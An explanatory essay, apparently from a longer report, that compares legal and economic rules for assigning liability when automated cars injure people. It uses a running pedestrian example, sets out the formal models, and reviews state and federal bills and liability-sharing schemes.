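In the hypothetical crash, the car took 1.2 seconds to brake. A careful human would have taken 1.5 seconds and hit the pedestrian harder, while a better system would have taken 0.5 seconds and stopped in time. The pedestrian lost $1 million and was 10% at fault.

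In a 2014 paper for Brookings, John Villasenor argued for keeping ordinary product liability because courts had adapted it to one new technology after another since the middle of the 20th century. He therefore thought firms should be free to sell automated cars before all the liability questions are settled. He wanted Congress to leave state injury claims alone, because any mistakes in a federal liability standard would apply in every state. He made a few exceptions. For example, he thought a carmaker should not be liable if another firm converts one of its ordinary cars into an automated one. Under this approach the pedestrian would recover $900,000 if she proved that the half-second system was a reasonable alternative, and nothing otherwise.

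Courts have handled the new questions about as well as Villasenor predicted. In *Benavides*, the judge applied Florida's existing tests to Autopilot. But Villasenor's argument offers little help to someone with a broken wrist, who cannot afford to litigate those questions.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, propose treating the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same care as a human driver. If it drove carelessly, the manufacturer would be liable, and the victim would not have to find the error in the code. This would fill the gap in the Texas and Arizona statutes, which define the system as the operator but don't specify which company is liable for its mistakes. Under this rule, the pedestrian would probably lose, because the car braked sooner than a careful human would have. She might still win by showing that a careful human would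 have driven more slowly on a dark street. If the car had taken 1.8 seconds to start braking, it would have hit her first, and she could have proved her case with little more than a timeline.

But the standard requires only human ability, so a manufacturer that could cheaply install the half-second system would have no legal reason to do so. The computer-driver rule therefore works better as an addition to product liability than as a replacement for it.

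The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Manufacturers would finance a fund that pays for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated cars. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but they could no longer sue manufacturers over those injuries. The scheme would begin only when a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated. Under it, the pedestrian would be compensated regardless of how quickly the car had braked. Lawyers could still argue about what "arising from" means, much as they could about "caused by" in the British Act.

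Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, designed a liability rule for a future in which nearly all cars are automated. Each party to a crash would pay for the crash's losses, but the money would go to the state instead of the victim. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) describes this as effectively a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

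The state should get the money so that each side in a crash bears the full loss. Suppose two automated cars collide and the people in each lose $100,000. If each side compensates the other, each ends up bearing only $100,000, even though either could have prevented the whole $200,000 loss by using a safer car or staying at home. If each side instead bears its own loss and pays the state for the other's, each bears the full $200,000.

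Victims would have to rely on their own insurance. By the same logic, the car's side would pay the state $1 million for the pedestrian's crash, and she would receive none of it. The state could use the money to compensate people without insurance, but compensating them fully would bring back the problem Shavell's rule is meant to solve.

| Rule | What decides the outcome | What the car's side pays | What the pedestrian receives from it |
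|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product liability | Whether a better design was reasonable | $900,000 or nothing | $900,000 or nothing |
| Computer driver | Whether a careful human would have done better | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Manufacturer enterprise responsibility | Whether the car's operation injured her | Her losses, as the scheme values them | The same amount |
| Payment to the state | Whether the car was involved | $1 million | Nothing |

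### What a rule does to spending on safety

Suppose a robotaxi lasts 200,000 miles and its manufacturer can choose one of three sets of sensors. The figures below are invented. "Strict liability" here means the manufacturer pays for every injury, even if no one proves a defect, and "negligence" means it pays only if it chose worse sensors than a court considers reasonable.

| Sensors | Cost per car | Injury losses per car | Total | Manufacturer's cost with no liability | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
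|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Better | $6,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Best | $12,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 |

The better sensors have the lowest total cost. They cost $6,000 and prevent $12,000 of injuries, whereas the best ones cost another $6,000 and prevent only $3,000 more. With no liability, the manufacturer would choose the basic sensors. If courts treat the better sensors as the reasonable choice, negligence leads the manufacturer to install them, because it would pay $6,000 for sensors instead of $20,000 for injuries. Strict liability leads to the same choice, because the manufacturer pays for both sensors and injuries, and the lowest total in the last column is $14,000.

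Making the manufacturer pay for more crashes therefore does not necessarily make the car safer. In this example, strict liability only changes who bears the remaining $8,000 in injury costs.

Negligence and strict liability can produce different designs when courts make mistakes. If a court wrongly accepts the basic sensors as reasonable, a manufacturer facing only negligence claims has no reason to improve them. Under strict liability, the court never has to judge the sensors. The manufacturer compares the costs itself, using data the court may never see.

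### What a rule does to the miles driven

With the better sensors, the remaining $8,000 of injuries comes to 4 cents a mile. Under negligence, injured people bear this cost. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays it and will probably pass it on to riders, raising the price of a ride from $1.00 to $1.04 a mile.

Under negligence, a passenger who values a trip at $1.02 a mile takes it and gains 2 cents a mile, while other people lose 4 cents. Under strict liability, she stays at home because the fare is higher. If the higher fare cuts the fleet's driving from 100 million miles to 96 million, society avoids $160,000 of injuries and passengers lose about $80,000 of benefit, for a net gain of about $80,000.

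That calculation assumes that passengers stay at home or walk. If they drive their own cars, and human driving causes 10 cents of injuries a mile, the same 4 million miles cause $400,000 of injuries instead of $160,000. A strict rule for automated cars and a more lenient one for human drivers could therefore make the roads more dangerous, even though the strict rule is better in isolation. In theory, the solution is to charge human drivers for all the harm they cause too, but none of the current bills on automated cars would do that.

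The effect on mileage also depends on how people pay. A robotaxi company can add 4 cents per mile to the fare. The maker of a privately owned car has to add $8,000 to the purchase price, which gives the owner no reason to drive less. Strict liability for the keeper, as in Germany, can provide that reason if the keeper's insurance premium depends on mileage.

### What the formal models find

Economists have studied these incentives with more general models. Friedman and Talley asked which rules would make both automated cars and the people around them careful enough. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft under his name alone, begins with two people, a driver and a potential victim, and adds up three costs:

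total cost = (chance of an accident × harm) + cost of the driver's care + cost of the victim's care

In the model, drivers take no care if the law makes victims bear all their own losses. If drivers must always pay in full, victims take no care because they expect complete compensation. The second result is exaggerated, since real pedestrians have other reasons to avoid being hit by a car. Rules based on fault avoid both extremes, as long as courts set the standard of care at the right level.

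Talley then replaces the human driver with software that avoids every accident its designers anticipated and behaves erratically in other situations. Designers can pay to anticipate more situations. He finds that two familiar rules can make everyone take the right amount of care, as long as human road users also have a duty to be careful. One is negligence applied to the design, and the other is strict liability with a reduction or defence when the victim was careless.

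When a crash happens even though everyone was careful, strict liability places the loss on the car's side, while negligence leaves it with the victim. Talley expects too few people to switch to automated cars if strict liability applies to those cars while only negligence applies to human drivers. He also notes that some states, including Pennsylvania and Oklahoma, do not reduce product liability awards when victims were careless. In those states, the pedestrian could recover $1 million instead of $900,000, and the model predicts that people around automated cars will take too little care.

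Talley considers it almost meaningless to ask whether an algorithm took due care at a particular moment, since its designers made the relevant choices earlier. Widen and Koopman's rule would have courts ask that, but the two views are closer than they seem, because a court can compare a car's behaviour with a careful human's without supposing that the car made a choice. A manufacturer that has to pay whenever its cars drive badly still has a reason to design them well. Talley's picture of software as rigid and rule-bound is also out of date, since driving systems trained on large amounts of data often handle situations that nobody programmed them for.

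Di and colleagues built a more elaborate model with three kinds of decision-maker. A lawmaker sets the standards of care, a single manufacturer chooses the quality of its sensors, and human drivers choose how carefully to drive. All the automated cars are at Level 5, and human drivers can always recognise them. When an automated car and a human-driven car collide, the human's share of the loss is:

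(S<sub>H</sub> / C<sub>H</sub>) / (S<sub>H</sub> / C<sub>H</sub> + S<sub>A</sub> / C<sub>A</sub>)

If the law expects the same level of care from the human and the automated car, but the car actually takes twice as much care as the human, the human bears two-thirds of the loss. If the lawmaker instead sets the human's standard twice as high as the car's, and the car still takes twice as much care, the human bears 80%.

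In the basic simulation, people drive less carefully around automated cars than around each other, which economists call moral hazard. As the share of automated cars rises to about 70% of traffic, the manufacturer installs better sensors and human drivers become less careful around its cars. Beyond that point, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and human drivers become slightly more careful again. Human carelessness cancels only part of the benefit, so total crashes and social costs still fall as automated cars spread. Roads also become safer overall when sensors are cheaper, because the cars improve by more than enough to offset the extra carelessness of human drivers.

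These results follow from functions the researchers chose, so they show what could happen but not how large the effects will be. The attempt to match the model to real data is also shaky. Di and colleagues divide 69 crashes by 8,295 incidents and report a human crash rate of 0.08, but the correct result is about 0.008. Their rate for Waymo is 0.0027, from 25 collisions divided by 9,359 disengagements (moments when a human had to take over). The corrected human rate is therefore about three times Waymo's, not 30 times. Even this corrected comparison is of little use, because incidents and disengagements are different things.

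### The case for limiting liability

The main argument for limits is that liability delays safer cars. In the robotaxi example, each mile driven by a person instead of a robotaxi adds 6 cents in injury costs. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from accidents the biggest obstacle to widespread adoption. De Rugy (2026), in *Trial Lawyers and Labor Unions Scheming To Thwart the Driverless Vehicle Revolution*, blames unions as well. Lawyers earn fees from injury claims, but manufacturers would also save money if the law limited those claims, so who profits does not settle the argument.

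There is a better case for limiting punitive damages, because a small chance of a huge award can add more to a manufacturer's expected liability than ordinary compensation does. Suppose each crash that causes $1 million of harm also carries a 1% chance of a $200 million punitive award. That chance adds $2 million, so the manufacturer's expected liability is $3 million for $1 million of harm. It may then spend too much on precautions or keep a useful product off the market.

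Economists also argue for awards above the victim's loss because many victims never claim. In the example of the three sets of sensors, if only three in ten injured people recovered anything under strict liability, the basic sensors would cost the manufacturer $6,000 and the better ones $8,400, so it would choose the basic ones. Multiplying each award by about 3.3 would correct this. The argument does not justify an award 200 times as large as the loss, or any multiplier for a spectacular fatal crash that was always going to lead to a lawsuit.

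Supporters of limits also want compliance with federal safety rules to be a defence, so that juries cannot condemn in hindsight what a regulator accepted. American law already gives similar protection to makers of some high-risk medical devices, once the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed and approved the device. But NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the standards, so a defence based on regulatory approval makes little sense for cars.

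The law can also limit manufacturers' liability in exchange for a fund that compensates victims. Since the late 1980s, a federal tax on vaccines has paid for a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault, and the law restricts lawsuits against the manufacturers. Abraham and Rabin's scheme has a similar structure. Without a fund, restricting claims benefits manufacturers by leaving victims to cover their own losses.

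### The trial lawyers' answer

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued in *Driven to Safety* (2017) that courts had always adapted liability law to new vehicle technology, and that the threat of a lawsuit makes manufacturers take safety seriously. Villasenor, who does not earn fees from such lawsuits, agrees on the first point. The association has also pressed Congress to stop companies from sending injury claims to private arbitration, where there is no jury and usually no public record.

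Lawsuits can also uncover facts that regulators miss. The missing crash data in *Benavides* was found only because the claimants could sue. This argument is stronger while federal rules on automated driving are limited, since a court may be the only public body that examines a particular design.

The evidence that liability has delayed driverless cars is weak. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles without any special protection from injury claims. This counts against the claim that ordinary liability makes the business impossible, though it does not show what smaller firms would have done under less strict liability.

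### Florida's failed bill

Florida considered one of the broadest limits. Leek (2026), in *SB 1616*, proposed to protect manufacturers and developers of "advanced driving systems", a term that covered driver assistance as well as automated driving. They would not have been liable for a system's design, warnings or performance unless the claimant proved one of these things by clear and convincing evidence:

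- A known manufacturing defect in the hardware directly caused the harm.
- The system broke a federal safety standard for such systems.
- The system was operating outside its operational design domain.
- The company committed fraud or deliberately concealed a known and dangerous defect.

The pedestrian would almost certainly have received nothing from the manufacturer. Slow software is not a hardware defect, federal standards for driving systems barely exist, and the car was driving in conditions it was designed for. Proof that the half-second system was cheap and already on sale would have helped her only if the company had concealed what it knew. She could have sued an independent fleet operator for its own carelessness, but that claim would have been weak because the car drove slightly better than a careful human.

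The bill would also have removed most of the *Benavides* claimants' case. Operational design domains would not have applied to Level 1 or Level 2 vehicles, so the claimants could not have relied on Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers used Autopilot. Punitive damages would have required fraud or concealment, and a manufacturer could have avoided them by proving that its design was state of the art.

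The bill's provisions on warranty claims also seemed to conflict. One subsection shielded manufacturers from breach-of-warranty claims, while another provided that the bill did not limit "any claim based on breach of warranty". A court might have reconciled them by reading the second to cover only warranties unrelated to the driving system, but the text did not make that clear.

Supporters could say that Florida's SB 1616 offered certainty to firms deciding where to operate. It would have done so by making injured people bear the loss in most cases, without creating a fund or an insurance requirement in return. Under the economic reasoning above, it would also have weakened the incentive to improve software, since manufacturers would rarely have paid for a bad design. The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *SB 1616*, 2026).

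### The bills in Congress

Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. It can stop a state from regulating a product, stop injured people from suing under state law, or both. News reports on self-driving bills often don't make clear which kind of pre-emption is involved.

Under a savings clause in the current vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence and most product liability. A federal standard can still block some claims. In 2000 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose between different restraints. In 2011 it allowed a claim over a Mazda's lap belt, because the regulator had not considered the choice of belt important.

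| Bill | Stage reached | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | House subcommittee, February 2026 | Require a safety case and limit state regulation |
| BUILD America 250 Act | House committee, May 2026 | Create federal rules for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles |
| Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act | Introduced in the Senate, August 2026 | Bar claims that a vehicle should have exceeded federal standards |

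The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would require the safety case to explain how the system detects and responds to pedestrians and which criteria the manufacturer used to judge its performance. If the manufacturer promised in its safety case that the car would brake within half a second and it took 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian could use the document as evidence against the manufacturer.

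An earlier draft of the bill would have barred states from imposing various restrictions on a manufacturer's vehicles once it had a compliant safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) warned in January that the draft's savings clause was so ambiguous that it threatened negligence and product liability claims. It also objected that states could not require manufacturers to hand over video of serious crashes. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, had "grave concerns" about the bill's broad federal authority.

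According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, compliance with the federal rules would not erase common-law liability. If so, the pedestrian could still sue, but a manufacturer might borrow Honda's argument and say that Congress had deliberately left the choice of design to manufacturers. A clause that expressly preserved design claims would protect her better than a general one.

Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers supported the bill, while unions opposed it. The subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) shows no later action on it as a separate bill. Smart Cities Dive reported that Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

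The BUILD America 250 Act is a large transport funding bill with a section on automated commercial vehicles. It would not cover an ordinary robotaxi. A committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2, and it then awaited a vote of the full House, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the committee vote, despite its title. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says the bill could override at least some state and local regulation. On 18 November, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners were still trying to stop it.

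While the House committee was considering that bill, Mast (2026) proposed a much more direct limit on liability in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida*. The amendment would have reversed the savings clause, so that a manufacturer that complied with a federal standard was exempt from common-law liability "for failure to exceed such standard".

Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced the same idea in August in the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations support the bill because they want consistent rules across the states. Their concern is reasonable, since juries in different states can effectively require different designs. But the bill would make federal minimum standards the most that an injured person could demand.

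The bill would bar claims that a vehicle should have exceeded "applicable motor vehicle safety standards", so its effect on the pedestrian would depend on the word "applicable". If no federal standard covers how quickly an automated car must react, she could argue that there was no standard to exceed and that the bar does not cover her claim. The manufacturer would reply that its car met every standard that did apply.

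A larger problem could arise if Congress passed this bill together with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would make having a safety case a federal safety standard. A manufacturer with a compliant safety case could then argue that any claim for a better design would require it to exceed that standard. Since the manufacturer writes the safety case, it could largely define its own liability. Congress could avoid this by stating that a safety case never counts as a standard for that purpose.

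Any of these bills that has not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Promises to accept liability

Manufacturers can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, then told the BBC that this applied only if a flaw in the car's design caused the accident. A customer who misused the technology would be liable, as would another driver who caused the crash.

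With those conditions, the promise adds little to ordinary product liability. The pedestrian would still have to show that a 1.2-second delay was a flaw. Mercedes-Benz also said it would take responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused, but the person in the driver's seat still had to take over when prompted. A crash during a handover could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the promise applied.

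BYD made a more useful promise in 2025, when it offered to cover losses from its automated parking system in China so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. Parking losses are cheap to cover, though, because the cars move slowly and most damage is to paint and bumpers.

A company's statement to the press may also be hard to enforce. A car buyer might argue that it was part of the bargain, but a pedestrian has no purchase to base that argument on. The company's written terms can limit what its publicity offers, for example by sending a robotaxi passenger's claim to arbitration. Such terms do not normally bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, so she may be freer to sue than the passenger.

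A legislature can turn this kind of promise into a duty. Since 2016, Michigan has required manufacturers that run certain automated fleets to assume liability for each incident in which the driving system is "at fault". The victim then knows which company to claim from, but a court must still decide what fault means for software. The manufacturer would probably owe the pedestrian nothing under Widen and Koopman's test, but it could owe her $900,000 if fault meant failing to match a feasible half-second system.

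## Dividing liability among several parties

A carmaker that pays for a crash may not have made the car's cameras or maps. Wyatt (2019), in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles*, expects different suppliers to provide the processors, sensors, communications, maps and software. Some early lawsuits named several defendants. After a Tesla hit stopped cars on a highway, its driver sued both Tesla and the service centre that had replaced a sensor. Another Tesla driver, who hit a car left on a Florida highway, sued both Tesla and that car's owner. These were only allegations, and Wyatt is a defence lawyer whose clients benefit when other parties share liability.

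"Distributed liability" is a loose name for dividing responsibility among several parties. It covers the separate questions of how the parties should split the cost and how much the victim can collect from each. A country can split the cost among six firms and still let the victim collect all of it from one.

### What the shares could be based on

Suppose the pedestrian's crash had several causes. The car took 1.2 seconds to start braking, 0.7 seconds longer than the better system would have. A faulty camera from a supplier added 0.3 seconds, and the manufacturer's slow software added 0.4. The fleet operator had received two warnings about the camera but kept the car in service. This time the pedestrian crossed with the signal, so she was not at fault.

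| Basis for the shares | What decides them in this crash |
|---|---|
| Causal contribution | How much the camera, the software and the operator each added to the harm |
| Duty breached | How badly each firm failed at its own job |
| Control over the risk | Which firm could have prevented the crash most easily |
| Common enterprise | Which firms helped to build the car |
| Pool | Nothing, because a fund pays without finding shares |

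Causal contribution doesn't produce a single answer, even though it sounds like the most objective basis. Measured in seconds, the camera caused 43% of the extra delay and the software 57%. But correcting the software alone would have stopped the car about 10 centimetres short of the pedestrian, whereas if only the camera had been corrected, the car would still have hit her at about 15 km/h. The operator added no delay, but if it had acted on the warnings, the car would have been in a workshop at the time.

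Better records would help a court establish the facts. Oham, Kanhere and colleagues (2018), in *A Blockchain Based Liability Attribution Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a shared ledger that manufacturers, technicians, insurers and the cars themselves would write to, and that none of them could alter unnoticed. It would store crash data, maintenance reports, and each instruction to install an update, along with whether the car carried it out. The transport authority, police and courts could use a separate part of the ledger for disputes. Such a ledger could prove that the operator had received the camera warnings, but a court would still have to decide whether ignoring them deserves 10% of the blame or 40%. Oham and colleagues also suggest that a driver with a history of hard braking could be blamed for a collision, but that history is weak evidence of what caused a particular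 crash.

### The Korean proposal

Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of South Korea's road traffic authority, wants to divide responsibility by duty. At a seminar at the National Assembly on 10 August 2026, he argued that investigators should ask which party had which role, authority and duties, and whether it carried them out, instead of asking who was driving, according to iNews24's *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* (2026).

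Kim's list of parties includes the operating company, manufacturer, system provider, safety manager, remote assistant, maintenance firm and any driver. A manufacturer would have to explain what its system can and cannot do, and correct defects quickly. A safety manager would have to check the car's condition, and a repairer would have to look after its sensors. Kim would apply the same approach to criminal responsibility, so that a bad outcome alone would not make anyone guilty. He also proposed a single statute to cover permits, safety management, crash investigation, liability and punishment, which are now spread over several laws.

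Dividing responsibility by duty lets each firm know in advance what it must do. In the pedestrian's crash, the operator's failure would be easy to prove. But if every firm did its job and the car still braked late, there would be no breach on which to base each firm's share of the liability.

Kim's outline, as iNews24 describes it, includes neither percentages nor a rule on who pays the victim. This matters less in South Korea than it would in California because Korean law, much like Japanese law, already makes whoever operates a car for their own benefit pay for injuries, and insurance covers the claim. Since 2020, Korean law has also expressly allowed insurers that pay for an automated car's crash to recover the money from whoever is legally liable. The duties in Kim's outline would therefore mostly affect these recovery claims. Insurers would need evidence for them, but Cheon Ji-yeon of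 the Korea Insurance Research Institute said in June 2026 that insurers struggle to get vehicle data directly, iNews24 reported.

### The human and the car as one system

Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, assigns liability partly by control over the risk. One of her starting points is that liability should follow the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the pedestrian's crash, this principle gives reasons to hold either the manufacturer or the operator liable. The manufacturer had the most control over the fleet because it chose the camera, could test the whole car and could update its software. But the operator could have prevented this particular crash by paying for an afternoon's repair.

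Robertson writes mainly about driver assistance, where a human and a computer share the driving. She argues that courts should treat the two as a single system and ask whether it is unreasonably dangerous in practice. Suppose a car hands control back two seconds before a bend, but its driver needs four seconds to react. A court that judged the software and the driver separately would find that the software worked as intended and the driver was slow. Under Robertson's approach, the design is at fault because it requires people to react faster than they can.

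This would counter the tendency, described earlier as the moral crumple zone, to blame the nearest human. The same reasoning could apply to a robotaxi company that gives one remote assistant too many cars to watch. Treating the human and the car as one system helps a court identify a defect, but it doesn't help the court calculate each party's share of liability. A jury could accept Robertson's argument and still put most of the blame on the driver, as the *Benavides* jury did when it assigned Tesla 33%.

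The percentages of fault also depend on who assigns them. Robertson describes an experiment in which sitting judges assigned more fault to an automated car than to a human driver, and awarded more compensation when the automated car caused the accident. Moving ten percentage points from one firm to another shifts $100,000 of the pedestrian's loss.

The court also faces the legal difficulty of comparing two different kinds of responsibility. The operator was careless, while the manufacturer may be liable for a defect even if its engineers took every reasonable care. Some American states avoid a similar comparison when the victim was careless. Others make it, and Robertson notes that Iowa's statute expressly requires it in strict liability cases.

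### Vladeck's common enterprise

Some crashes may have no explanation. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, imagines a driverless car programmed to avoid hitting people, even if it must steer into a brick wall. When a woman darts in front of it, the car instead brakes gently and injures her, and nobody can trace the decision to a defect.

Vladeck would make the companies that built the car strictly liable in such cases, without proof of a defect. He argues that the victim did nothing wrong, that the companies can spread the cost through their prices, and that a predictable rule is better for innovation than an expensive search for somebody to blame. He would keep ordinary product liability wherever the evidence suggests a defect, even one that nobody can locate. In 2013, for example, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a car that accelerated by itself, although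 the claimants could not isolate the cause. Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

He considered making the manufacturer pay alone, but saw two problems. Suppliers may make the most complicated parts, and they would have less reason to improve them if they never paid. The manufacturer also could not recover any of the cost from suppliers, because a claim against a supplier normally requires evidence that its part was defective, and in these cases there is none.

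Vladeck's solution adapts the doctrine of common enterprise liability. American courts use it to hold each company in a group liable for what the others do when the companies are really one business, with shared offices, managers and bank accounts. He admits that applying it to carmakers and their suppliers would be a substantial departure. It would cover companies that work towards the common end of producing a driverless car, even if they operate separately and none of them has done anything wrong.

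The victim would no longer have to work out which part failed, but the companies would still have to divide the bill, and there is no obvious way to do that without assigning fault. Suppose five firms built a $100,000 car and one of them supplied a $500 camera. If they split the pedestrian's loss equally, the camera supplier would owe $200,000. If they split it by the value of their parts, it would owe $5,000. Neither figure depends on how good the camera was. Each supplier would pay only part of the cost of its own mistakes, plus part of the cost of the other firms' mistakes, so the scheme does little for the incentives Vladeck wanted to protect.

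Courts would also need to decide which firms belong to the enterprise. It seems absurd to include the maker of a two-dollar fuse if that firm could have to pay the entire $1 million.

Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that proposals to overhaul ordinary liability are unnecessary because modern machines record accidents in such detail that courts can infer from the data who was at fault. If he is right, courts would need Vladeck's rule for very few crashes. But even a complete log does not show whether a design was defective, as the pedestrian's case showed, and a neural network's strange decision may still have no explanation.

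### Three old cases about unknown culprits

California's Supreme Court dealt with related problems long before automated cars.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at about the same time. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the injured man would have lost against both, because neither hunter was more likely than the other to have shot him. The court instead made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. Since neither could, each was liable for the whole injury.

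This would help the pedestrian if she had proved that both the camera and the software were defective but could not show which one caused the crash. It would not help if only one part was defective and she didn't know which, because the court would then be putting the burden on a firm that had done nothing wrong, whereas both hunters had been careless.

The patient in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) had his appendix removed and woke with a shoulder injury. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say who had hurt him. The court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and expected them to explain what had happened.

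The pedestrian is in a similar position to the patient, since the companies have the data and she does not. But the hospital staff had been looking after the patient and might have known something about the injury, while a camera supplier that shipped its product two years before the crash knows nothing about it. Only the firm with the log can explain the crash. An injured shoulder after an appendix operation also strongly suggests that somebody was careless, which a collision with a pedestrian at night does not.

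*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that many companies made from the same formula and sold to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed a claimant to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. In 1988 the same court decided that each company owed only its own share, so a claimant could not make one company pay for companies she had not sued.

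Market-share liability suits cars least well. A car has a number plate and its software has a version number, so the victim can usually find out who made them. Driving systems also differ in how dangerous they are, unlike pills made from one formula. Suppose fleet A drives 80 million miles and hits eight people, while fleet B drives 20 million miles and hits 16. If market share were measured in miles, fleet A would pay 80% of the compensation even though it hit only a third of the people. The method might be useful for an interchangeable part, such as a chip that several suppliers make to the same design, if nobody recorded whose chip went into which car.

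### When one of the firms is bankrupt

Suppose a court divides responsibility for the earlier crash, in which the camera, the software and the operator all played a part. It assigns 50% to the manufacturer, 30% to the camera supplier and 20% to the fleet operator. The pedestrian lost $1 million, but the supplier is bankrupt and uninsured, so nobody can collect its $300,000 share.

| Rule | Manufacturer finally pays | Operator finally pays | Fund pays | Pedestrian receives |
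|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, she collects from the manufacturer | $800,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | $1 million |
| Joint and several, she collects from the operator | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | $1 million |
| Several | $500,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | $700,000 |
| Reallocation | About $714,000 | About $286,000 | Nothing | $1 million |
| Fund for unpaid shares | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
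| Fund for all injuries | Its contributions to the fund | Its contributions to the fund | $1 million | $1 million |

The joint and several rows assume that a firm which has paid the pedestrian can recover from each other firm only that firm's percentage, so whichever firm she picks bears the supplier's share. If she happens to pick the operator, it pays $300,000 more than it otherwise would, which is hard to justify. German law avoids this by making the remaining debtors share whatever one of them cannot pay.

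Reallocation has the same effect. Each firm starts with its own share, and the court then divides the missing $300,000 between the solvent firms in proportion to their fault, here five to two. Under an American model law of 1977, a careless claimant also bears part of the shortfall. If the pedestrian had been 10% at fault and the firms 45%, 27% and 18%, she would receive about $863,000 instead of $900,000.

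Several liability is the only rule in the table that leaves the pedestrian without full compensation. Its defenders say that a firm should not pay for harm somebody else caused. That argument is reasonable for the operator, which did not choose the camera supplier. It is much less persuasive for the manufacturer, which chose the supplier and, unlike the pedestrian, could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance. The fairest arrangement may be to make the manufacturer pay the supplier's whole share, as in the first row, but by rule rather than through the pedestrian's choice of defendant.

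A claimant may also have trouble suing a supplier that is solvent. The US Supreme Court has narrowed the places where a claimant can sue a company, and Robertson warns that an injured person may be unable to sue the manufacturer and its parts supplier in the same court. Under several liability, the manufacturer can then blame the absent supplier, and the pedestrian must sue again elsewhere to collect the 30%. The second court might also divide the blame differently. Robertson suggests that software updates could make it easier to sue both companies together, because a company that sends an update into a state may give that state's courts power to hear a claim about the update.

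### What vaccine and nuclear funds can teach

The way a fund raises its money affects safety. The American vaccine fund charges a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. An injured person applies to the programme before suing. If her illness is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. She can reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design. If a fund for self-driving cars copied that restriction, it would block the pedestrian's main claim.

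A car fund would be easier to run than a vaccine fund in one respect, because it is often hard to know whether a vaccine caused an illness but clear when a car has hit a pedestrian.

The comparison fails on the tax. A flat charge does little harm when the products are standardised and a regulator has approved each one, but cars vary more. If each injury in the example of the two fleets costs $100,000, a fund must raise $2.4 million, or 2.4 cents a mile. Fleet A would pay $1.92 million although its crashes cost only $800,000. Fleet B would pay $480,000 for crashes that cost $1.6 million, so the safer company would subsidise the more dangerous one. The fund could charge each fleet according to its record, but it would then work much like an ordinary insurer. The same choice applies to Abraham and Rabin's manufacturer-financed fund.

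A smaller fund that covered only unpaid shares would have less effect on incentives. If bankrupt firms left $3 million unpaid in a year and automated cars drove a billion miles, a levy of 0.3 cents a mile would cover the shortfall. With the fund in place, some manufacturers might take less care over whether their suppliers could pay. The fund could reduce that risk by making manufacturers pay the unpaid shares of suppliers they had not required to carry insurance.

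International conventions dating from the 1960s make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance. Victims cannot sue the suppliers, and the operator can generally recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. In the United States, the operator of each large plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

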